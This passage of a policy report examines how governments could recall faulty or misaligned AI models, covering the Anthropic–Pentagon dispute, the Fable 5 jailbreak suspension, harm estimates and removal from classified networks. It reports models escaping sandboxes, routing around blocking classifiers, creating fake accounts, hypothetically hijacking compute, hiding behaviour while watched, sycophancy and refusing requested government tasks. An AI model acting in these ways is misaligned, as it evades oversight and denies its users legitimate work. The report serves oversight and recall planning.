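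According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had recognized the fault, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, two of them after OpenAI had recognized the fault.

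The final stage took 24 hours even though OpenAI controlled the service and already had the replacement. OpenAI moved gradually to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The older version took over as OpenAI withdrew the faulty one, so users kept access to the service.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Its early assessment was that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the fault in combination. That possibility is a further reason to test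 a retrained model as a whole.

An agency could match this speed only if it had kept the earlier version and its approval still covered that version. It would also need to be confident that the earlier version was better, and Anthropic's results show why it might not be. In the hacking exercises, the older Opus models and Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% to 39% of runs, far less often than Mythos 5. But Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape its sandbox in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5. An agency that went back from Mythos 5 to Sonnet 4.6 might therefore see fewer severely harmful actions but more escape attempts.

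Restoring a model's old weights may not restore the rest of the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends rehearsing rollback as a full recovery procedure that also covers settings, tool versions and the agent's stored memory. If the faulty model wrote misleading notes into that memory, the earlier version could read and act on them.

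### Weighing the harm of keeping the model

Operators can roughly estimate the danger with simple arithmetic. Suppose an agency's model performs 20,000 tasks a day and one in 100,000 causes serious harm, an average of 0.2 incidents a day. If the agency keeps using the model during a 210-day wait for an authorized replacement, it should expect 42 incidents. Restricting the model to a fifth of its tasks would reduce this to 8.4.

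Withdrawing the model would reduce the number to zero, but some of the work would go undone, which might also cause harm. Suppose one undone task in 50,000 leads to a comparably serious harm. The table compares the three options, first with all tasks equally important, and then with 90% of the harm from lost service concentrated in the 20% of tasks that the agency keeps.

| Option | Incidents caused by the model | Total, if all tasks matter equally | Total, if the kept fifth matters most |
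|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model fully in use | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Restrict it to a fifth of tasks | 8.4 | 75.6 | 16.8 |
| Withdraw it | 0 | 84 | 84 |

If all tasks are alike, restriction is never the best option, because its total always falls between those of the other two options. Restriction becomes worthwhile when the agency can identify the tasks that matter most or carry the least risk. An agency loses this advantage if it cuts every office's quota by 80%.

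The estimate also assumes that the danger is spread evenly across tasks. Suppose instead that the model misbehaves only in long tasks where it can run commands. There are 200 of these a day, and one in 1,000 causes serious harm. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but the agency should expect no incidents if it bans all 200 tasks, and still 42 if it keeps them all because they are its most important work. The average rate is therefore of little use until someone works out what triggers the fault.

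If the model acts strategically, there may be no stable incident rate on which to base an estimate. It could behave well while staff watch it closely after the notice, then act when an opportunity arises. Copies of the same model could also respond to the same trigger on the same day, and one deliberate act of sabotage could do more damage than dozens of ordinary incidents. Anthropic found no evidence in its four incidents that the models were evading oversight or pursuing goals beyond the assigned task, so an estimate based on averages is easier to defend there. A low incident count is a weak reason to keep using a model that has deceived its operators. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. The company shuts it down and holds back earlier versions until it has checked them for the same behavior.

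### Reviewing the work the model has already done

Stopping the model does not correct the reports, code and decisions it has already produced. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how such effects outlast a withdrawn system, using the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority flagged possible fraud with an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. The algorithm was not a modern language model, and officials' own conduct contributed to the harm, but the families' debts remained after the authority stopped using it.

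Frimpong proposes that an organization first preserve the system's outputs, decision logs and data, and a record of what people did in response. On a classified network, this should happen before anyone wipes the storage, because the disposal rules also cover the model's data and test results. The organization then checks which records the model may have contaminated, corrects them, and gives people a way to challenge past decisions. A named official remains responsible for the rest of the cleanup.

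An agency can rarely reread everything. The hypothetical model above would have completed 1.8 million tasks in ninety days. One possible way to narrow the review is to screen in two stages, as Anthropic did when it searched for unauthorized internet access. Its first pass selected about 1.9% of the transcripts for closer review, and the same proportion would leave the agency with about 34,000 tasks. But Anthropic was looking for obvious signs such as web addresses, which a subtly slanted intelligence summary wouldn't contain. Reviewers might instead start with the outputs that led to the most serious decisions.

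Reviewers should judge the model's actions separately from its explanations. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. An agency that uses AI for the review should avoid the recalled model and closely related models, which may share the fault.

Some of the damage will be irreversible. An agency can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot recall a message that someone has already acted on. Organizations also have a reason not to look closely, because documenting their own failures creates evidence that others can use against them. Frimpong doubts that many would do so voluntarily and suggests that regulators or procurement contracts require the review and protect people who disclose failures in good faith. On a government network,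 an authorizing official could make the review a condition of approving the replacement.

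## Who can order a model switched off

No US official has general authority to order every copy of an AI model switched off. Several officials and companies can each stop part of a model's use, under laws and contracts mostly written for other purposes.

### Who can act, and under what power

| Who | Source of the power | What an order reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Federal security rules | The systems in that official's charge | Other officials' systems |
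| Agency head | Authority over the agency's staff and systems | The whole agency | Other agencies |
| Contracting officer | Stop-work and termination clauses | The vendor's work under one contract | Copies the agency already holds |
| Federal cybersecurity authorities | Emergency directives | Civilian agencies, or national security systems | Faults that pose no security threat |
| Vendor | Its contract and its control of the servers | Every customer it hosts | Copies on other people's machines |
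| Commerce Department | Export controls | Foreign nationals' access | Use by Americans |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | Purely military systems |

The FDA has separate powers over medical devices.

An agency head can act within a day. On Friday, February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to do so. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of that week. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff on Monday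 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, an agency would do this before it needs to switch a model off.

The court later held that most of these agencies had acted unlawfully, partly because they gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. It did not question the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor. An agency that withdraws a model because of a documented fault would have a stronger legal case than one that does so to punish a company, but it should still record its reasons when it acts.

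A contracting officer can order a vendor to stop work, usually for up to 90 days under the standard federal clause. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders in March.

Only in cybersecurity emergencies can one agency quickly order others to act. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue emergency directives to civilian agencies. In early 2024, it gave them about two days to disconnect remote-access products made by Ivanti that attackers were exploiting. The director of the National Security Agency has a similar power over national security systems. A model that breaks into other systems would probably justify such a directive, but one that subtly slants intelligence summaries might not.

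The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power written specifically for AI models. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the Act, "withdrawal" means stopping further supply, and "recall" means taking back or disabling what customers already have. The power took effect on August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead, so the process could be slow in an emergency.

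Congress has not given any US agency an equivalent power. By December 4, 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. But recalling a model is harder than blocking its release, and a recall law would also need to cover copies already installed on customers' machines.

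### How the government got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the healthcare technology company Paubox, both models use the same underlying technology, but Fable 5 has extra restrictions around biology and cybersecurity. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

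A suspected jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, triggered the order. Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic, reported it to the government. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced the order to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Officials then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. The officials complained that he had not taken the problem seriously enough, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173*.

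The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but a hosted service can identify the country a request comes from more easily than the user's citizenship, and the statement mentions no grace period for checking. Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models the same day and left its other models running. According to Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Anthropic said this was the only way to comply in time.

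Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous, saying it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could check its comparison with other models.

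Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and warned that recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases. This is a reasonable objection to a recall rule with no severity threshold, but it doesn't settle how severe a jailbreak must be before the government should act.

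Anthropic's staff met administration officials in Washington on June 15. On June 30, 18 days after the order, the company announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic had agreed to add guardrails and classifiers designed to block jailbreaks.

Fable was suspended because a user might get around its safeguards, not because it was misaligned, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did write that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure its "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could address the safeguard problem with a filter, which might not be enough for a misaligned model.

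Fable 5 was also a commercial service on servers Anthropic controlled, so the company could restore it without a new authorization to operate. But the company and the government still had to agree on what was wrong and what would fix it, and restoration took more than two weeks. Removing accreditation from the process would therefore not guarantee a quick return to service.

Export controls are also a poor tool for recalling a government's own model. They restrict who may receive a technology, so an order like this one would probably not stop cleared American staff from using a copy already on a classified network. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, criticized the lack of rules for turning off a model. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models if a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

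### The dispute over a military off-switch

Whether Anthropic could also turn off Claude on the Pentagon's networks became a central question in two lawsuits.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, and Anthropic refused. In early March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let him exclude its products from certain military systems.

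The government's case rested mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to its two prohibitions.

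Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the episode as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

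The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter a critical tool can endanger an operation even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. The argument is strongest for a hosted model, which a vendor might suspend because of a billing dispute, a court order or a mistaken safety alarm.

Anthropic replied that it had no such power over an installed model. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reported its claim that it could neither see nor control Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The district court found the evidence for this unrebutted:

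- Claude's weights do not change after installation, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model.
- An update requires a completely new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it for use.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A safeguard in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the safeguard cannot intervene.

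The government then shifted its argument from remote access to future versions, saying that Anthropic could secretly build its own policy preferences into a model before delivering it. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers also argued that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like physical hardware. The district court answered that many defense technology vendors could hide unwanted functions in an update, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

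The two courts reached opposite results under different laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the government, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

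Under § 3252, the district court found no reason to think that Anthropic would covertly sabotage its model. It also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur.

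The D.C. Circuit held that § 4713 requires no bad motive. On the off-switch point, it reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models forever. The majority took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

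The district court had given little weight to one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, a refusal can have the same effect as a shutdown for the person who needs the answer, even if nobody at the vendor intervenes.

In her D.C. Circuit dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.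 United States Department of War*.

The arrangement that protects the military from its vendor also makes recalls harder. If Anthropic discovered that an installed Claude model was misaligned, it could only warn the Pentagon and wait. The government's point about opacity makes that warning more valuable, because if Pentagon testers cannot reliably find a change that a vendor has hidden, they may also miss unintended misalignment. D.C. Circuit judges made a related point at oral argument in May, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "the model is still unpredictable".

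Neither statute fits the recall of a misaligned model well, because both concern what a person might do to a product, and a model can become misaligned through training that everyone involved thought was sound. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading might cover that case, but no court has decided the question. The Pentagon could stop using a model on its own systems without either statute, through ordinary orders and procurement rules.

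Contractors present a harder problem. The Justice Department told the California court that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. The law firm Wiley reported this in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. After a recall for misalignment, this gap could let contractors keep delivering code written by the model even after the Pentagon had removed every copy from its networks.

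### What vendors' contracts allow

OpenAI negotiated a different arrangement for classified work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026), it said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI would run and update its own safety filters and keep cleared employees involved. It could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

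These terms could speed up part of a recall. If OpenAI found that a model misbehaved in long hacking tasks, it might add a filter within hours instead of sending a notice and hoping someone acted on it. Its cleared employees might also recognize the fault in classified records. But a vendor that can update filters can also block legitimate military work, intentionally or by mistake. The Pentagon therefore let OpenAI keep a form of control that Anthropic said it did not have.

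Outsiders cannot easily judge how much protection the filters would provide. According to the district court, Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was describing a rival that had just won a deal his company had lost. OpenAI's right to terminate would also be of limited use in a recall, because the model could be faulty even if the government had followed every term of the contract.

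Standard government purchasing terms may discourage a vendor from suspending a dangerous model. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for many agencies, has long used a clause that bars software suppliers from unilaterally revoking or suspending the government's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks the government has broken the agreement must pursue a legal claim and keep performing in the meantime. The clause protects agencies from being cut off in a dispute, but a vendor that wants to suspend a misaligned model would need an explicit safety exception or the agency's consent.

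An exception like that should be narrow. It could cover cases where the vendor has evidence that the model itself may cause serious harm, but not disagreements about how the government is using it. The two can be hard to separate. Anthropic, for example, presented its prohibition on autonomous weapons partly as a judgment about what Claude could do reliably. The contract would therefore need to specify what evidence counts, such as repeated test failures or a confirmed incident.

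### A duty to warn and a deadline to decide

A possible compromise would leave the government with the authority to switch the model off but set a deadline for it to respond to a warning. For example, a contract might give the vendor, say, 24 hours to report a confirmed fault and the government another 72 hours to decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the model. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

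| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | Likely time to act after the vendor confirms a fault | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor hosts the model and may suspend it | Vendor | Minutes to hours | A mistaken or ill-timed shutdown |
| Vendor runs filters in a government cloud | Vendor can block some actions, the government can stop the model | Hours for a new filter | The filter misses the fault or blocks needed work |
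| Government runs an installed copy | Government | No fixed limit | Nobody acts on the warning |
| Installed copy with a duty to warn and a deadline | Government | Up to four days for a decision | A rushed decision |

When a fault is rare, a short delay in switching the model off does little harm. In the earlier example, the model causes an average of 0.2 serious incidents a day, so a 72-hour decision period would add 0.6 expected incidents and a month of indecision would add six. A mistaken shutdown could be worse. In the same example, lost service causes 0.4 comparable harms a day, so an outage as long as Fable 5's would cause about seven.

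Those averages are no help if a model is actively attacking something. Mythos 5's unsanctioned activity in the AISI test lasted about three days, so it could have started and ended within the 72-hour decision period. The contract should require the operator to cut the model's access to other systems as soon as a serious warning arrives, then use the 72 hours to decide what to do next. Local administrators would need standing permission to cut access without waiting for the authorizing official.

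The contract should also say what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the model automatically stays in full use, an official can avoid responsibility by doing nothing. Automatic withdrawal would be safer in some offices, but it would let the vendor shut the model down by issuing a warning that nobody answers. For most systems, a better default is to keep the temporary restrictions in place until someone decides. Critical systems may need their own rule, agreed before the model is installed.

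The Fable 5 case suggests that even a few days for review could help. A 72-hour period starting when the order arrived would have ended on Monday evening, after Anthropic's staff met with officials. The government might still have ordered the suspension, but before customers lost access, both sides could have compared the jailbreak with what other models could do.

However, a deadline does not guarantee a careful decision. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and he and the president announced their measures before Michael had written the memo justifying them. The D.C. Circuit accepted that urgency could justify hearing from the company afterward, but that review did not end until June 3, three months after the formal designation. A recall contract could require a short written record at the time of the decision, listing the evidence, the less drastic options considered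 and the date of the next review. That would take an official an hour or two and would help other officials who have to make the same decision about their own systems.

Anthropic and the government would have to warn each other, because Anthropic can warn only about faults it finds outside classified networks. The government would need to report suspected misalignment to Anthropic in a form that the company's cleared staff could examine. Otherwise, a fault that appeared only in classified work might never trigger the deadline for responding.

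Vendors would also need protection when they give safety warnings. Michael treated an executive's questions about one operation as evidence that Anthropic might disable its software, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation that followed. After that, a vendor may hesitate to tell the Pentagon during a conflict that its model is unsafe to use. The contract could state that a good-faith safety warning is not grounds for excluding the vendor, but such a clause might not bind a defense secretary acting under § 4713. Congress could remove that uncertainty by writing the protection into the statute.

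## Removing a model from classified networks

After an official orders a model off a classified network, staff have to find every copy, stop it and check that it has stopped. The short section on decommissioning AI systems in DoD's guide deals mainly with what to destroy and which manuals to follow. It suits a system at the end of its life better than one that must be stopped immediately, and it does not cover agents, passwords or evidence. For those, an operator would have to adapt ordinary security breach procedures.

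| Step | How it can fail | What reveals the failure |
|---|---|---|
| List every system, contractor and copy | A product uses the model under another name | Network traffic or bills that no listed system explains |
| Cut access at the shared gateway | Some systems connect to the model directly | The model's servers stay busy after the cut |
| Revoke or limit each authorization | One official acts and another does not | Approval files that still list the model |
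| Disable agents and stored credentials | A program uses a copied password | Login attempts from accounts that should be idle |
| Preserve logs and a sealed copy of the weights | Old logs delete themselves on schedule | Gaps in the dates |
| Delete the rest | A backup restores the model months later | A scan of a restored backup |
| Confirm that use has stopped | Staff sign a form without checking | A test request that gets an answer |

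Every later step depends on the list, but staff shouldn't wait until it is complete to start. In the first hour of an emergency, they can cut the connections they know about, and they can repeat the remaining steps for each copy they find later.

### Finding every copy

The quickest way to start listing the systems that use a model is to search their authorization files. DoD's guide recommends that when a Pentagon unit adds a model to a system, it record the model's source, training background and test results in that system's file. The list would be incomplete, because the guide dates from July 2025 and does not apply to systems that were already in operation. US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Some programs are also so secret that the person compiling the list may not be allowed to know they exist. Those programs' own security staff would have to do the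 search and report only that they had finished.

Contractors' systems are harder to search. In July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and report it through an online form. But a contractor may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude, because software companies build on one another's products (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026). Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said in Alper (2026), *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, that contractors may also struggle to establish that their software contains no open-source code that originated with Anthropic.

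Self-reporting therefore mostly finds uses that people already know about. To find others, a contractor could require its suppliers to name the models in their products, and network staff could look for traffic that no declared product explains. An inspector who found Claude on a company's network would still have to work out which projects it served, because the Pentagon eventually limited its ban to defense contracts, which let companies keep using the model for civilian customers.

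Recalling one faulty version would require a shorter but more exact list than the Air Force laboratory's. Contractors would have to know which version they were running, and a product that always calls the vendor's newest model may have used several versions in a year.

A copy that a unit has fine-tuned, or trained further on its own data, may not match the hash in the developer's notice. Staff can look instead for very large files, busy AI chips and records of who received the original weights. Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the adjustments in a small separate file called an adapter. An adapter doesn't work without the original model, so removing the original disables it. If somebody has merged the two into a new file, that copy will still run after the original is removed.

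The list should also distinguish software that runs the model from software the model helped write. Palantir, a defense contractor, supplies the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Code like this can keep working after the model is removed. That may not matter much if the model was removed over a contract dispute, but if the model was misaligned, someone has to review the code before anyone relies on it again.

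### Stopping the model and its agents

A shared gateway passes requests from many users or applications to a model, so a single administrator can stop most of the use at once. On February 27, 2026, the day of the president's order against Anthropic, the General Services Administration told agencies that its shared AI platform, USAi, would suspend all Anthropic models immediately, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's national security users reached Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, so stopping it everywhere would have meant acting on each platform.

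Administrators often set a gateway to send requests to a second model when the first does not respond. If they cut access to a recalled model at the gateway and the second model is an earlier version of it, users may keep getting answers from a model with the same fault, and nobody will complain about an outage. The administrator should check where requests are going after the cut.

The authorizing official can forbid only the model by attaching conditions to the system's existing approval. The order also needs to cover models awaiting authorization or purchase. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a pending request to authorize a Claude model. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told units to remove Anthropic's products from the department's purchasing lists and marketplaces as well as its networks. Otherwise, a unit that had missed the order could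 have bought the model again.

Disabling agents was probably a small part of removing Claude. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, said that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, appeared only in tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. Disabling agents may be a larger part of the next recall, since Pentagon staff were training sailors to build them in July, as a photograph in Vincent's report shows.

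Staff should stop the model and, at the same moment, revoke the passwords, access tokens or digital certificates that the agent uses to log in to other systems. Stopping only the model can leave programs that the agent wrote or scheduled running under its accounts. If staff revoke only the credentials, a misaligned agent may look for another way in, as Mythos 5 often did when a classifier blocked it.

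Staff should also search for accounts the agent opened itself, because Mythos 5 created several fake ones during the AISI incident. Watching the revoked accounts for some weeks is worthwhile too, because a failed login is harmless and shows that something staff missed is still running.

### Keeping the evidence and deleting the rest

Investigators need some of the material that the disposal rules require staff to destroy. Before deleting anything, staff should save the logs, the settings, the model's standing instructions, any memory its agents stored, and one copy of the exact weights. The researchers who replayed Mythos 5's attack needed both the model and a record of what it had been doing.

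Some of this evidence may exist nowhere else. Anthropic could not replace Claude Gov's risk scores, for instance, after a hasty wipe.

Staff should encrypt the sealed copy, keep it offline and require two people to open it. They should record its hash on the day they seal it, because a different hash later would show that the file had changed. They should also keep the software needed to run the model, because without it investigators may be unable to load the weights a year later.

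A removal order should explicitly exempt the copy kept for investigators. Davies told Pentagon units to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. In the part of the memo quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, she limited exemptions to "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A copy for investigators does not obviously qualify. That mattered little in a contract dispute, but in a recall for misalignment, the same wording could lead a conscientious administrator to destroy the evidence.

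DoD refers cloud operators who must delete a model to its security requirements for cloud computing, and other operators to a separate standard for national security systems. Destroying the encryption key in a cloud is quick, but it makes only the copies encrypted with that key unreadable. An unencrypted copy that an engineer saved on another server for testing would still be usable.

On an air-gapped network, the weights may have arrived on a portable drive after someone checked them on another computer, so staff need to search the drive and that computer too. Backups remain a risk for longer, because an administrator might restore one after an unrelated failure and bring the model back without noticing. The simplest test is to restore a recent backup on an isolated machine and scan it for the model.

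Preserving evidence is more urgent than deleting the model, because many systems overwrite old logs automatically. Deletion can wait a few days if the model has stopped running and nobody can restart it.

### Confirming that use has stopped

An announcement is weak evidence that a model has been removed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on Monday, March 2, that the department was terminating all use of Anthropic's products, but its staff were still removing the models later that week. A signed certificate is stronger evidence because a named person can be held to it. The Pentagon required contractors to certify full compliance by its deadline, but Turner's point about open-source code applies here too, so a contractor could sign in good faith and be wrong.

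Active checks are more reliable. Staff can send a test request to every address where the model used to answer, scan storage for its files, and have inspectors from another unit visit a sample of the sites that reported having no copies left. If one in twenty of the sampled sites still has a copy, the other sites' reports need to be rechecked.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude in 2026. This was a planned replacement after a contract dispute, and nobody had found the model misaligned, so it is a poor guide to how fast the department could stop a dangerous model. The military also wanted to keep Claude. US forces relied heavily on it inside Maven for classified operations against Iran, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). A person familiar with its use told CBS News that its main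 task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports.

Davies warned in her memo of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" from adversaries who might exploit vulnerabilities, but she still allowed 180 days. The department evidently preferred to keep using Claude until it had a replacement. Two of the dates in the table below come from Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) and Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026), which describe how it found one. The last date comes from a BBC report, as retold by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

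| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump and Hegseth order the removal, with six months for the Pentagon | District court |
| March 2 | 3 | The Pentagon starts testing other models | The Star |
| March 6 | 7 | Davies sets a deadline 180 days away, September 2 | Breaking Defense |
| March 17 | 18 | The chief AI officer says the transition is more than a month from starting | Bloomberg |
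| April 2 | 34 | A second memo moves the deadline to September 29 | Breaking Defense |
| May 1 | 63 | Seven companies agree to supply AI for classified networks | Martin |
| May 21 | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order | Breaking Defense |
| July 9 | 132 | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | Breaking Defense |
| September 10 | 195 | Emil Michael says about 90% of the work has moved | Vincent |
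| October 5 | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 정 |

The court dates Davies's first memo to March 5, a day earlier than the press did.

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on August 27. Davies's two memos were almost identical, but each allowed 180 days from its own date, so the second extended the deadline by 27 days. A recall order should give its deadline as a calendar date so that reissuing the memo doesn't extend it.

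The orders also took a long time to reach the people who had to carry them out. The Air Force did not issue its memo, which was less than a page long, until May 21. According to Alper, the March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's formal notice is dated July 9. Some of its contractors had apparently heard earlier. The laboratory gave contractors until August 1 to find every use of Anthropic's products and until September 1 to remove them. The notice went out 132 days into the 186 days between Hegseth's announcement and the September 1 deadline.

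This delay is the part of the case most likely to recur in an emergency, because it did not depend on how hard Claude was to replace. A faster route already exists for ordinary security flaws. US Cyber Command sends alerts and orders to the owners of Pentagon systems, and DoD's guide tells the owners of AI systems to apply the patches. A recall order could be sent the same way, although contractors' own networks might need a separate notice.

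Only Davies could grant exemptions. A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and she said she would grant them only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". She also told officials to prioritize removing Claude from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. The two instructions are hard to combine because the systems that had to drop Claude first were also among those with the best case for an exemption. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests". It is unclear whether Davies granted any.

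In a recall for misalignment, such an exemption would leave the faulty model in the most sensitive places. An official who had to grant one could at least set an expiry date and keep the recall notice's interim restrictions in force. Neither measure was necessary in the Pentagon's case, because it trusted the model enough to use it in a war.

Much of the time went into finding a replacement. The Pentagon tested models with 25 heavy AI users from five regional commands, on a separate platform from Maven, where the replacement would eventually have to work. The models gave different answers to the same prompts, and users got the best results by rewording the prompts for each model, so keeping Maven's existing prompts and changing only the model would have been risky.

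### Conflicting accounts of the removal

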